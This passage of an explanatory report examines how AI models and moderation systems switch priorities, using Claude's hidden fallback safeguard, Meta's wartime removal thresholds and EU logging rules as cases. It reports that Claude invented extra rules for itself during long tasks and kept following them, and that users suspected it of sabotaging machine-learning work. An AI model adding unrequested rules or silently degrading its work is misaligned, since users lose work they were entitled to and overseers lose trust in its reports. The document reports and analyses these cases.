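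Claude's current system gives users the most information, but it is much weaker at letting them challenge a fallback. Anthropic uses feedback to refine its classifiers but does not promise a decision on each report. Organisations can apply to its verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Like OpenAI's trusted access, these programmes change what a customer may do in future. For some API refusals, developers can contact support with the request's identification number. None of these options lets an individual user put their case to someone who must decide whether the fallback was right. Any legal right to an explanation is a separate matter.

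Age verification has the opposite strengths. OpenAI's overview describes little that would tell an adult about the mistake, but an adult who finds out can prove their age.

### Whether to disclose the trigger

A company can disclose that a switch happened, which category of rule caused it, or exactly which part of the request crossed which threshold. Anthropic's dispute with researchers was mainly about whether to disclose the switch at all. The argument for keeping the threshold secret is stronger than the argument for hiding the switch.

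When Anthropic withdrew the safeguard, it explained why it had been hidden. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, which allowed the company to launch quickly and, it said, with very few false positives. This is a real advantage, since most users would probably prefer a hidden check that affects 0.03% of traffic to a visible one that interrupts far more harmless work.

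How much to explain also depends on the possible harm. Anthropic says that Fable 5 could significantly help someone trying to develop a biological weapon, and that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. A detailed explanation that helps an honest biologist understand a refusal could also help an attacker disguise the next request more convincingly. A hospital has less reason to hide the number of free beds that triggers crisis care, because a patient could not use that number to make a weapon.

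Critics replied that secrecy breaks a basic expectation, which Fortune summarises as the expectation that a tool will either do what a user asks or say that it won't. According to Understanding AI, the researcher Nathan Lambert argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned". Others worried that academic researchers measuring Fable 5's ability to help with machine learning might have unknowingly published a score for a deliberately weakened model.

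Secrecy also makes Anthropic's claim of few false positives hard to check. Users can report a mistaken fallback only if they know it happened. If the safeguard is hidden, someone who gets a bad answer may blame the model, their own prompt or chance. Anthropic might therefore receive few complaints either because mistakes are rare or because users don't recognise them.

Users still distrusted Claude after the policy ended. In late November 2026, users accused it of sabotaging their work on machine learning. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic replied that the company had not trained it to do so, as Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports. He acknowledged that not telling users about the restrictions in June had been a mistake. He attributed some of the trouble to excessive caution, saying that Claude can make up extra rules for itself during a long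 task and keep following them when they are no longer useful. Anthropic saw this in more than one model and in its internal work. As a temporary remedy, it suggested asking Claude to review those rules and drop the ones it no longer needs.

If Arbus is right, no classifier triggered the change of priorities that these users met, so they saw no fallback notice. They could not easily tell the change from sabotage, and they knew that Anthropic had concealed a restriction on similar work before. Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude*, a Vietnamese news report, adds that Arbus said Anthropic no longer weakens answers about AI research while the model is running, but had limited Fable 5.2's abilities in that field. The report implies that Anthropic did this in training. Such a limit would apply to every conversation, so Anthropic could describe it in the model's documentation but would have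 no change of regime to display during a conversation.

Some critics object to the rule itself, and telling users about each fallback does not resolve that objection. Willison welcomed the reversal but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction on language-model development entirely. Fortune (2026) quotes Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, who proposed that the leading company give everyone else access to its best model and stop using it for its own frontier research.

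Companies have other ways to discourage probing. Anthropic charges API customers for some refusals that arrive before any output, including those for biology and language-model development, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Its 30-day retention rule helps it find attacks spread over many requests. Identity checks let OpenAI and Anthropic give verified users more freedom. Each method has drawbacks for honest users, who may pay for a mistaken refusal or give up some privacy, but none requires the company to hide that it has restricted an answer.

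The misuse argument is therefore a much stronger reason to withhold exact scores and thresholds from the public than to hide the switch. Anthropic's current arrangement roughly follows this distinction. Users don't get enough evidence to prove that a classifier was wrong, but the company could still keep that evidence and show it in confidence to an outside reviewer.

### A change of capability as well as priorities

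Fallbacks are an imperfect example of a changing value regime because they also change how capable the assistant is. The triage assistant changes only its weights, but when Fable 5 falls back to Opus 4.8, a different model responds. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scored 80% and Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of difficult software engineering tasks. On the hardest part of another coding test, FrontierCode, Fable 5 scored 29.3% and Opus 4.8 13.4%.

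A worse answer after a fallback may therefore have nothing to do with greater caution. If Opus 4.8 proposes a faulty fix for a program, it may have misdiagnosed the bug. Opus can even answer a question that Fable 5's classifiers block, because its lower capability makes the answer less dangerous. Anthropic has given more weight to preventing misuse, partly by limiting how good the answer can be.

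The cases differ in how much they change the system's capability and how much they change its priorities. Codex resembles Claude because it sends suspicious requests to a model with less cybersecurity capability. ChatGPT's safety routing also changes the model, but OpenAI chose the new model because it handles sensitive conversations carefully, and a reasoning model is not necessarily less capable. Age prediction fits the definition best because the under-18 rules restrict what ChatGPT will do for a person whichever model answers.

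A user can also select Opus 4.8 from the start, perhaps because it costs less. The replies they get would carry the same model name as replies after a fallback, even though no check had judged their request risky. The log has to include the refusal category as well as the model to record a change of regime.

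## Meta's lowered removal thresholds after 7 October 2023

A company can also change a system's priorities without switching models or rewriting a rule. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, lowered the thresholds for automated removal so that its systems removed posts from Israel and Gaza more readily. Users never see these thresholds. Much of the public detail comes from two appeals to the Oversight Board, an independent body whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta.

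### How a threshold weighs safety against expression

A moderation classifier gives each post a score for how likely it is to break a rule. The confidence threshold is the score at which the system removes the post automatically. Suppose a classifier scores 1,000 posts, 270 of them harmful. Suppose also that its scores are accurate probabilities, so that about 80% of the posts scored around 0.8 really are harmful. With these invented figures, three possible thresholds might work out as follows:

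| Threshold | Harmful posts removed | Legitimate posts removed | Harmful posts left up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 95 | 5 | 175 |
| 0.7 | 175 | 25 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 235 | 65 | 35 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 removes 140 more harmful posts and 60 more legitimate ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. As with ChatGPT's age prediction, if removing a legitimate post is r times as bad as leaving a harmful one up, the threshold should be r / (1 + r). Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.5 therefore means counting a wrongful removal as equally bad as a missed harmful post, rather than nine times as bad. Meta can change this weighting without changing its written rules.

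In practice, scores are often not accurate probabilities, and the best threshold also depends on how many human reviewers are available. If reviewers can check every post scored between 0.5 and 0.9, the company can set a high threshold for automatic removal. When posts surge and reviewers fall behind, it has to leave those posts up or remove them without review. A company might therefore lower a threshold partly because its reviewers can no longer check all the doubtful cases.

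### What Meta changed

Meta's change was at least partly a change in values. According to the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision, Meta lowered the thresholds to prioritise safety, knowing that it would remove more content. The lower thresholds made Meta less likely to miss harmful posts when reviewers were scarce, but more likely to remove legitimate ones.

According to the Oversight Board, Meta lowered the thresholds for four policies: Violent and Graphic Content, Hate Speech, Violence and Incitement, and Bullying and Harassment. The lower thresholds applied to content originating in Israel and Gaza, in every language. Meta described them as temporary but had not restored the earlier levels by 11 December 2023. The Board's decisions don't give the old or new values.

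UPI (2023) reported that Meta removed or marked as disturbing more than 795,000 pieces of content in the three days after the attack. This figure is weak evidence of the change's effect, because it combines removals with warning labels and people were also posting far more violent material than usual.

### The Al-Shifa video

In the second week of November, an Instagram user posted a video of the aftermath of a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. It showed dead or injured people, including children, and the user blamed the Israeli army in the caption. Meta's systems removed the video under the Violent and Graphic Content policy, which prohibited videos of visible internal organs outside medical settings. The user appealed, and the systems rejected the appeal without any person having looked at the video, because the classifiers indicated "a high confidence level" that it broke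 the rules.

After the Board selected the case, Meta said it could not conclusively determine that the video showed internal organs. Meta added that even if it did, the video should have stayed up behind a warning screen because the user had posted it to raise awareness. Meta restored it with a warning screen. In December, the Board overturned the original removal and approved the restoration, but it objected to Meta excluding the video from recommendations, which limited how many adults would see it.

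The Oversight Board concluded only that the lower threshold "may have" contributed to the mistake. The reference to high confidence suggests that Meta might have removed the video under the usual threshold too, but "high" is too vague to be sure. A record of the video's score, the threshold in force and the usual threshold would show whether the lower threshold led to the removal. For example, if the usual threshold were 0.9 and the crisis threshold 0.5, Meta would have removed a video scoring 0.95 under either threshold, but one scoring 0.6 only under the crisis threshold.

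The removal would have been wrong even with a score of 0.95. The classifier may have misapplied the rule by misclassifying an injury as exposed organs. According to the Board, the rule itself was also flawed because it did not let reviewers put a warning screen on such videos, even though the policy's stated purpose was to let people condemn or document atrocities.

Some evidence also suggests that Meta stayed in its crisis regime too long. The Board accepted that an emergency can justify temporarily putting safety ahead of expression. But it noted that the challenges in Gaza in November were not the same as those during the attacks of 7 October, when terrorists used social media to broadcast their atrocities. Journalists had limited access to Gaza, so videos from people there had become more important. Meta applied the same lower thresholds in both periods, and the Board mentioned no condition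 in its decisions that would have ended them.

### The hostage video

The other case involved a different kind of change. About a week after the attack, a Facebook user posted a video of a woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her, and urged people to watch it to understand what had happened. Meta had already added a copy of the video to a Media Matching Service bank, a store of known material that its systems use to find and remove identical posts. Meta removed the post under its Dangerous Organizations and Individuals policy, which prohibited footage of the moment of a terrorist attack on visible victims, even when shared to condemn the attack.

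That policy is not one of the four whose thresholds Meta lowered, so the lower thresholds probably played no part in this removal. In its *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* decision, the Oversight Board found that the removal followed Meta's rules at the time and that the strict rule was initially justified to protect the hostages' safety and dignity. But families were soon sharing such videos to campaign for the hostages' release. Meta made an exception for them and, after the Board took up the case, restored the post with a warning screen. The Board overturned the original removal and again objected to Meta keeping the restored post out of recommendations.

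From about 20 October, Meta applied the exception for hostage videos only to accounts in its cross-check programme, which guarantees extra human review for selected users. It extended the exception to other users on 16 November, but only for new posts. For nearly four weeks, Meta could therefore allow a video from one account and remove the same video from another. A record explaining a removal in that period would have to include the date, the rule and which accounts the exception covered.

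### What Meta told users

Meta published a notice about its response to the war on 13 October 2023, but the threshold it mentioned was for recommending posts, not removing them. Axios' *Social media firms scramble to curb wartime misinformation* (2023) reported that Meta was lowering the threshold at which its technology would stop recommending posts that might break the rules. Lincoln Daily News reported the same measure, along with a temporary rule against identifying hostages. A later update covered unwanted comments, according to Fox Business' *Meta unleashes plan to control 'potentially unwelcome or unwanted' comments*, and users could opt out of that measure.

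None of these reports mentions lower thresholds for removing posts. The Board cites Meta's notice for the hostage rule and for a decision not to penalise accounts after some automatic removals, but none for the removal thresholds. It learned the scope of the thresholds from Meta while deciding the cases.

| Measure | When it began | Public notice |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold for withholding recommendations | By 13 October | 13 October |
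| Lower thresholds for removing posts | After 7 October | None identified in the news reports or Board decisions |
| Hostage videos allowed from cross-check accounts | About 20 October | 5 December |
| Hostage videos allowed from all accounts | 16 November | 5 December |

A user who had read that Meta was recommending fewer posts would have had no reason to think it was also removing more posts on weaker evidence. The person who posted the Al-Shifa video told the Board that the removal showed bias against the suffering of Palestinians. Without the score and the thresholds, that person could not tell whether the cause was bias, a temporary setting that also covered Israel, or both.

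The Board had previously advised Meta to tell users when automation removes their posts. Meta reported that it had done this worldwide, but the Board was still waiting for evidence. Even with such a notice, users would learn only that a machine had made the decision, not that Meta had changed its settings.

### The Crisis Policy Protocol and later disclosures

Meta followed the Oversight Board's advice to create a protocol for choosing emergency measures. Meta's *Crisis Policy Protocol* (2023) describes it as an internal framework for balancing speed, global consistency and flexibility. In the hostage case, the Board could not tell whether the exception came from this protocol or staff had improvised it. The Board also didn't know the exception's exact scope, the criteria for using it or what would end it. It again advised Meta to announce such exceptions, how long they will last and when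 they expire. Idaho's announcements of crisis care gave at least the place, the reason and the start and end dates.

Meta has declined to publish the protocol as a separate policy. It argues that its published policies explain what people may post, whereas the protocol helps staff choose among the available measures. That distinction is reasonable for a staffing plan, but a lower removal threshold directly affects whether a post stays up.

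A similar problem arose in Syria in February 2025, when Meta gave its reviewers confidential guidance that let users share official communications from the interim president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, whom its rules still classed as a dangerous individual. The guidance became public only when the Oversight Board announced two cases about earlier posts. In *Posts Sharing Speeches in Syrian Conflict* (2025), the Board found that enforcing an unpublished policy failed the human-rights requirement of legality, because people must be able to know the rules that restrict their speech. It recommended new crisis measures to help people in a conflict get information, and said Meta must make each measure public when it uses it.

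Meta promised only to assess whether it could add such a measure. Its reply, *Posts Sharing Speeches in Syrian Conflict* (2025), discusses what the measure might contain but includes no commitment to announce its use.

Progress on related recommendations has also been slow. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) introduced Meta's progress report in March 2026. In the progress report's appendix, Meta declined to build tools for correcting user notices that cite the wrong rule, because it considers such mistakes infrequent. Meta was still deciding how to publish information about "spirit of the policy" allowances, which are exceptions it makes when a strict reading of a rule would defeat the rule's purpose.

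Meta now discloses more about which crises it has designated. In its human rights report for 2025, Meta (2026) names Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East as continuing crises under the protocol, and describes several measures it took in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The report's chapter on crises does not mention classifier thresholds, so readers cannot tell from it whether the lower thresholds for Israel and Gaza still apply.

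Meta explains in the same report that it tuned its systems in 2025 to require "a much higher degree of confidence" before removing posts. Unlike the lowered thresholds, this change favoured expression. Meta disclosed it without giving exact values, and could describe an emergency reduction in thresholds the same way without helping people evade the classifier.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

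The EU's Digital Services Act gives users a legal right to an explanation when a platform restricts their posts. Companies that break it can be fined up to 6% of annual revenue, and BNN Bloomberg described the war as one of the Act's first major tests. The Act covers services offered to people in the EU, so someone posting from Gaza would probably have had no claim under it. To see what the Act requires, suppose Meta had applied the lower thresholds to a user in Berlin who posted the Al-Shifa video.

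Article 17 requires Meta to send that user a statement of reasons. The table lists the statement's main required contents, with an invented example of each.

| Required content | Possible statement | Reveals the lower threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Type of restriction and, where relevant, its territory and duration | Video removed from Instagram everywhere | No |
| Facts and circumstances behind the decision | Video appears to show internal organs | Only if Meta counts the threshold as a circumstance |
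| Any use of automated means | Software detected the video and decided to remove it | No |
| The rule, and why the post breaks it | Violent and Graphic Content policy: visible internal organs | No |
| Ways to seek redress | Internal complaint, out-of-court settlement, courts | No |

The user could argue that the threshold is one of the facts and circumstances. Article 17 also requires the statement to be as precise and specific as reasonably possible, and to allow the user to seek redress effectively. Meta could reply that the threshold is a setting of its system rather than a fact about the video, and that the rule against showing internal organs had not changed. The article does not mention thresholds or scores, so Meta could probably comply without disclosing either.

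The complaint routes would have helped this user more than the explanation. Under Article 20, a platform must offer a free internal complaint system for at least six months after a decision, and it may not decide complaints solely by automated means. Meta's automatic rejection of the Al-Shifa appeal would not have met that standard. Under Article 21, the user could also have taken the dispute to a certified settlement body. The platform must engage in good faith, but the body cannot impose a binding solution.

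A person who watched the video might have restored it without knowing about the threshold, because they would be judging whether the video broke the rule. The user could then win the complaint without learning that Meta had changed its priorities. The threshold matters much more to the other people whose posts Meta removed in the same period, since it could explain why legitimate posts were disappearing more often.

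Such a pattern would be hard to identify in the Act's public database. Article 24 requires platforms to send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to the European Commission for publication there. The entries show whether software detected a post and whether it made the decision, but have no dedicated field for the score or threshold. In the invented example above, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 raises removals from 100 to 200. Removals would also reach 200 if the threshold stayed at 0.9 and twice as many people posted similar material, so the count alone could not show whether the platform had changed its priorities or received more of these posts.

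The two cases differ in the share of mistaken removals, which rises from 5% to 12.5% in the first and stays at 5% in the second. Platforms must publish indicators of their automated systems' accuracy and possible error rates, which they do in periodic reports. An average over several months could hide a few weeks of higher error rates in one region, unless Meta also published when it changed the threshold.

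## What the EU AI Act requires to be logged

The Digital Services Act governs what a platform tells its users. The EU's AI Act also governs what a system must be able to record about itself, but its logging rules cover only "high-risk" systems, a category that depends mainly on what a system is for. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) sets out when they start to apply under the amending regulation known as the Omnibus, which entered into force in July 2026:

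- **2 December 2027** for systems with a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or policing
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that the laws listed in Annex I already regulate, such as machinery and medical devices

These dates are sixteen and twelve months later than the original ones, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*.

### Whether the triage assistant is high-risk

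Point 5(d) of Annex III covers AI that sorts emergency calls or prioritises the dispatch of police, firefighters and ambulances, as well as "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". It probably applies to the assistant, which ranks emergency patients to decide who gets scarce care first, the ordinary meaning of triage. A supplier could still argue that triage happens when patients arrive at the hospital and that allocating an intensive-care bed is a later decision.

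*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that use in an Annex III field does not automatically make a system high-risk. Article 6 exempts some systems, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, but never systems that profile people. Profiling includes using personal data to predict someone's health. The assistant predicts how much a bed would improve each patient's chances, so it is very unlikely to qualify for the exemption.

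The rules would still apply to the hospital if a doctor approved each allocation. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, human involvement does not change the classification. The draft also treats linked AI systems as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. If the supplier sold one program that detects a crisis and another that scores patients, the rules would cover both, including the step that selects the regime.

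The assistant must also meet the Act's definition of an AI system, which requires it to infer its outputs from its inputs. Recital 12 excludes systems that only follow rules written entirely by people. A program that multiplied a nurse's ratings by fixed weights might therefore fall outside the Act, even though it could make the same wrong-regime decision. In what follows, a machine-learning model produces the ratings.

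If the assistant counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment, it could also be high-risk under Annex I. The supplier would then need advice on which date applies.

### The duties in order

Article 12 is a duty about design. In the text of the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The logs have to cover events relevant to three purposes:

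- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may have undergone a "substantial modification"
- helping the provider monitor the system after selling it
- helping the deployer monitor the system in use

*Article 12*, an annotated edition of the text, defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for when it first assessed the system, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A switch between two regimes that the provider designed would not count because it is planned, but an unplanned rewrite of the crisis weights after the sale might.

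For most systems Article 12 leaves the choice of events and fields open. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that looks for wanted people in a crowd:

- the start and end date and time of each use
- the reference database against which the system checked its input
- the input data that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

The last item relates to Article 14(5), which requires at least two competent people to separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

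An inspector can check for each of these four items. The minimum includes the input that led to a match, so a reviewer can examine a mistaken match. But a log containing only the minimum would not include the face of a wanted person whom the system missed. Similarly, a triage assistant that logs only its switches into crisis care would not record the cases where it should have switched but didn't.

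Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that let the deployer interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. Where relevant, these must describe how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs. The provider would probably have to explain both sets of weights and the threshold between them, because a score of 0.74 means little without them. But a doctor could not use the instructions to find out which regime was active at 02:14.

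Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to interpret a system's output, notice anomalies, and decide in a particular case to disregard, override or reverse the result. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance, treats disregarding, overriding and reversing as separate powers, each of which must work quickly enough to be useful.

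Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. That is far longer than the 25 hours for flight recorders, but if a family began asking questions after a year, the logs might already have been deleted.

### What the supplier and hospital would have to log

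The Act does not mention value regimes or anything equivalent, so applying it to the triage assistant requires interpretation. A regulator or court could disagree with what follows.

*ComplianceAtlas* treats six fields as mandatory, although Article 12 does not list them: the system's identity, a timestamp, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identity and any risk flags. If the inputs are a patient's two ratings and the output is the score, a reviewer can work out the active regime without a field for it. For example, Patient A has an urgency of 0.9, a survival benefit of 0.4 and a crisis score of 0.50. If w is the weight on urgency, then 0.9w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.50, so w is 0.2, the crisis weight.

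The calculation doesn't work when a patient's two ratings are equal, because the score is then the same under any weights. It also doesn't work for a language model that has no formula, and it leaves out the triggering evidence, namely the number of free beds and the threshold.

The bed count seems to be "input data" under the Act, which defines the term as data on the basis of which a system produces an output. But Article 12 explicitly requires input data to be logged only for biometric matches. A supplier could log every patient's ratings, leave out the bed count, and argue that it had complied.

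The best argument against that supplier comes from the first purpose in Article 12. Patient A could lose her bed, and possibly her life, because of a mistaken switch, so the switch looks like a situation in which the system presents a risk to health. Even if crisis care is a normal function, it can harm someone when it starts at the wrong time, so the supplier would have a weak case for saying that a switch made according to the rule is not a risk event. The supplier has a stronger case for not logging the evidence that triggered the switch, because Article 12 calls for a record of relevant events, and the supplier could treat the switch as the event and the bed count as merely its cause.

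Article 14 supports showing the regime to the doctor. *Agentic process evidence* cautions that keeping a log and enabling oversight are separate duties, so Article 14 could require a display without requiring anyone to store what it showed. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) links the two duties more closely, arguing that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty but still fail to support oversight, and that Article 14 is the stronger basis for demanding a meaningful record.

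| Provision | Active regime | Triggering evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12: logging capability, built by the supplier | Probably required, because a mistaken switch endangers a patient | Arguable, if nobody could identify the mistake without it |
| Article 13: instructions, written by the supplier | Description of both regimes, but not of which was active | Probably the threshold, but not that night's bed count |
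| Article 14: oversight, made possible by the supplier | Probably shown to the doctor; storage not mentioned | Arguable, if the doctor needs it to spot a false alarm |
| Articles 19 and 26(6): retention by supplier and hospital | Kept if the system logged it | Kept if the system logged it |

Under these articles, the hospital must monitor the assistant and keep the logs it controls, but it doesn't have to add fields that the supplier left out. It could insist on them in the purchase contract. Article 26(11) also requires the hospital to tell patients that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. Patient A would learn that software had ranked her, but the article doesn't require the hospital to tell her which priorities the software used. Article 86 gives her a separate right to an explanation.

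A non-binding guide to the logging rules from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), would lead a supplier to log more than the Act's text does. It lists the model's version, its configuration parameters, and the source of its input data among the common contents of a log. The triage weights are configuration parameters, so a supplier following this advice would record the value regime, even if the log didn't name it. In AESIA's example of an insulin-delivery system, the log records the patient's blood glucose before each dose (the evidence) as well as the amount given (the action).

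Suppliers may well leave the choice of regime out of their logs unless someone requires it. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), legal experts assessed documentation for fictional AI systems against the Act. The main weakness under Article 12 was that the systems often did not log their intermediate decision steps, which would include the choice of regime. The finding is only suggestive, since the systems were invented and a language model summarised the experts' comments.

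### Two standards that are still drafts

Technical standards are supposed to turn Article 12 into something engineers can build. If the Commission cites a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider following it has met the legal requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). Two draft standards deal with logging. The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies most of the technical detail, and the European draft, prEN 18229-1, refers to it and links it to the Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes this division of labour as deliberate, because it saves the European and international bodies from doing the same work twice.

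Neither ISO/IEC 24970 nor the European draft standard had legal effect under the Act by late 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 entered its final-draft ballot on 28 August, according to ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness*. The European draft went to national standards bodies for comment on 28 May, and publication is planned for 30 May 2027, about six months before the first deadline. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the first AI Act standard to reach the Official Journal was EN 18286, which covers providers' quality management.

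Both drafts use "trigger" or "event" for whatever causes the system to write a log entry. That is different from triggering evidence, which causes it to change regime. The 2025 draft of 24970, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), groups its logging triggers under three headings:

| Source of the trigger | Triggers listed in the draft's contents |
|---|---|
| Operation | Software errors, outlier input, potential attacks, user requests, their outcomes, transmission of user information |
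| Automated monitoring | Adversarial attacks, unwanted bias, out-of-domain inputs, model drift, logging of model development for audits |
| Human oversight | No separate items |

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), the German electrical engineering association's summary of the drafts, describes the human-oversight group as interventions by users or operators. The listed triggers do not include a change of mode or priorities. The frozen bed count might not trigger logging either, since a low number of free beds is neither a software error nor an unusual value for a busy hospital. VDE also lists "fallback mechanisms" among the information to log, but as part of error handling, and no error in that sense occurs when Claude passes a biology question to another model.

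The draft does allow changes of regime to be logged, since providers must choose which events to log according to risk. Their technical documentation must explain and justify their criteria. A triage supplier that did not log changes of regime would at least have to document criteria under which those changes did not matter, and an auditor could object to those criteria.

The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines an event more broadly, as a change of state "of any type" or a change in a particular set of circumstances. A switch from ordinary care to crisis care easily fits this definition. The draft's examples include changes in inputs from connected systems and in measures of data quality, which could cover changes in the bed count and the failure of its feed. A note adds that an event can also be an expected change that does not occur, which could cover a failure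 to enter crisis care during a real disaster.

Even under a broad definition, the provider selects the relevant events by assessing risk and doesn't have to log everything the definition covers. The contents page published by DIN (2026), the German standards institute, lists a table summarising the events to log and a separate clause on events that help the deployer monitor the system, so the final text could be more specific.

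The draft's account of traceability is more useful to the supplier and regulators than to patients. According to the draft, logs under Article 12 should let an authority or provider verify that the system was working like the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. The triage assistant could pass this test on the night of the frozen feed because it switched to crisis care as designed.

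The draft sets a stricter retention requirement than the Act's six-month minimum. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, logs must last until someone can identify and attribute the harm. Losing an intensive-care bed can cause such harm.

Standards for the display are further behind. AESIA's guide of December 2025 still described 18229-1 as covering logging, transparency and human oversight together. Transparency and oversight now have their own draft, prEN 18229-3, which Serbia's standards institute registered as a project in March 2026 (ISS, 2026).

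Patients and other affected people also have few ways to follow these choices. In November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Engineers decide what to record long before any dispute, often with debugging and cost in mind. A model essay published by ComplexDiscovery points out that a system with no field for uncertainty cannot record it. Similarly, a system needs a field for its value regime to record which one it is operating under.

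### The interaction-trace proposal

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that even a complete system log is "conformance-insufficient" for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to do what. Such logs usually cover inputs, outputs, timestamps, calls to other software, model versions and errors.

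It proposes a minimum schema with six elements. The entries below are invented, to show how each might apply to the triage assistant.

| Element | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Authority transition | At 02:14 the assistant stopped advising and began to allocate beds itself |
| Declared and observed system role | Declared: adviser. Observed: the doctor accepted all 40 recommendations within seconds |
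| Oversight checkpoint | The doctor had to confirm the allocation and did so |
| Repair episode | A clerk corrected an urgency rating copied into the wrong file |
| Grounding signal | The doctor confirmed which patient the assistant meant |
| Final decision ownership | The doctor on duty |

These entries would help patient A's family. An ordinary log might show that a doctor approved the allocation, while the second entry suggests that the approval was a formality. But the assistant's role is different from its priorities. It could remain an adviser all night, with the same doctor confirming every decision, and still change from ordinary to crisis weights. The schema would need another element to record this change. Its comparison of declared and observed roles is still a useful model for comparing recorded and effective regimes.

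Article 12 requires the automatic recording of events relevant to its three purposes. The legal argument is open to dispute because a provider could object that a doctor's habits are not events in its system. However, the third purpose is to help deployers monitor the system in operation, which is hard to do without knowing how staff use it.

The paper compares its schema with other proposals for governing AI agents and illustrates the schema with two cases, a synthetic hiring process and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. In *Moffatt*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares and refused to treat the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The passenger won with a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. The cases show what the schema could record, but not how often a real investigation has failed for lack of it.

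### Naming the events: automated lane keeping

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, takes a far more specific approach. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed on motorway-type roads until they ask the driver to take over. Every car with such a system must carry a data storage device, separate from the event data recorder that stores crash data. The original text requires an entry for each of these events:

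1. activation of the system
2. deactivation, with the reason: the driver used the off switch, or overrode the system by steering, accelerating or braking
3. a transition demand, in which the system asks the driver to take over, with the reason: a planned event, an unplanned event, an unavailable driver, an absent or unbuckled driver, a system failure, or braking or accelerator input from the driver
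4. reduction or suppression of the driver's input
5. the start of an emergency manoeuvre
6. the end of an emergency manoeuvre
7. a signal that triggers the event data recorder
8. involvement in a detected collision
9. the start of a minimum-risk manoeuvre, which brings the car safely to a stop if the driver does not respond
10. a severe failure of the lane keeping system
11. a severe failure of the vehicle

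Each entry must contain the event, its reason where the list gives one, the date, and the time to within one second. It must also be possible to identify the software version that was running. The regulation also requires the car to show the driver the system's status.

An inspector can test compliance with the list by activating lane keeping, braking hard enough to override it, and reading the device. The device should show an activation followed by a deactivation, with the correct times and braking as the reason for the deactivation. If either entry is missing, the car fails, even if the manufacturer considered the event irrelevant.

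An inspector could easily run the same test on the triage assistant by feeding it a falling bed count until it switched to crisis care, then checking the log for an entry. If there were none, the inspector would still have to persuade the supplier, and perhaps a court, that Article 12 required one. They would mostly argue about what "relevant" means. A law or standard that listed "change of priority weights, with reason" as a required log entry would settle that question in advance.

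Legislators could write such a list for lane keeping because it is one function with a handful of defined states. The AI Act covers exam marking, border control, recruitment and much else, and nobody could list every important event for all of them. General wording also covers systems that nobody has built yet, whereas a list has to be updated as the technology changes. For example, later amendments to Regulation 157 let lane-keeping systems change lanes, which the original list of events did not cover. A standard for a single use, such as emergency triage, could be as specific as Regulation 157 without any change to the Act.

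The regulation also requires only the category of each reason to be logged. "Unplanned event" might mean roadworks, heavy rain or a shadow wrongly detected as an obstacle, and the required entry doesn't include the sensor reading. An investigator could prove that the car issued a takeover request at 14:32:07, but would need other data to judge whether the request was justified.

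## What a record of the active regime would contain

The AI Act leaves suppliers to decide which events and fields matter. More detailed suggestions come from research on AI agents, programs in which a language model uses software tools for tasks such as sending emails or changing databases. Several 2026 papers discuss what an outsider would need to judge an agent's actions afterwards. None deals with value regimes, but most of their requirements also suit a triage assistant.

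Those requirements fall into four groups. The grouping is a synthesis, since each paper divides the subject differently.

- Evidence: the record contains the facts that someone would need to judge the choice of regime.
- Completeness: the log includes every such choice, including choices to stay in the same regime.
- Integrity: nobody has changed or removed an entry since the system wrote it.
- Replay: a reviewer can apply the recorded rules to the recorded inputs and get the same result.

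A log can meet one requirement and fail the rest. For example, an unaltered entry that reads only "crisis care, 02:14" has integrity but gives a reviewer almost nothing to judge.

### Why a missing field can prevent a verdict

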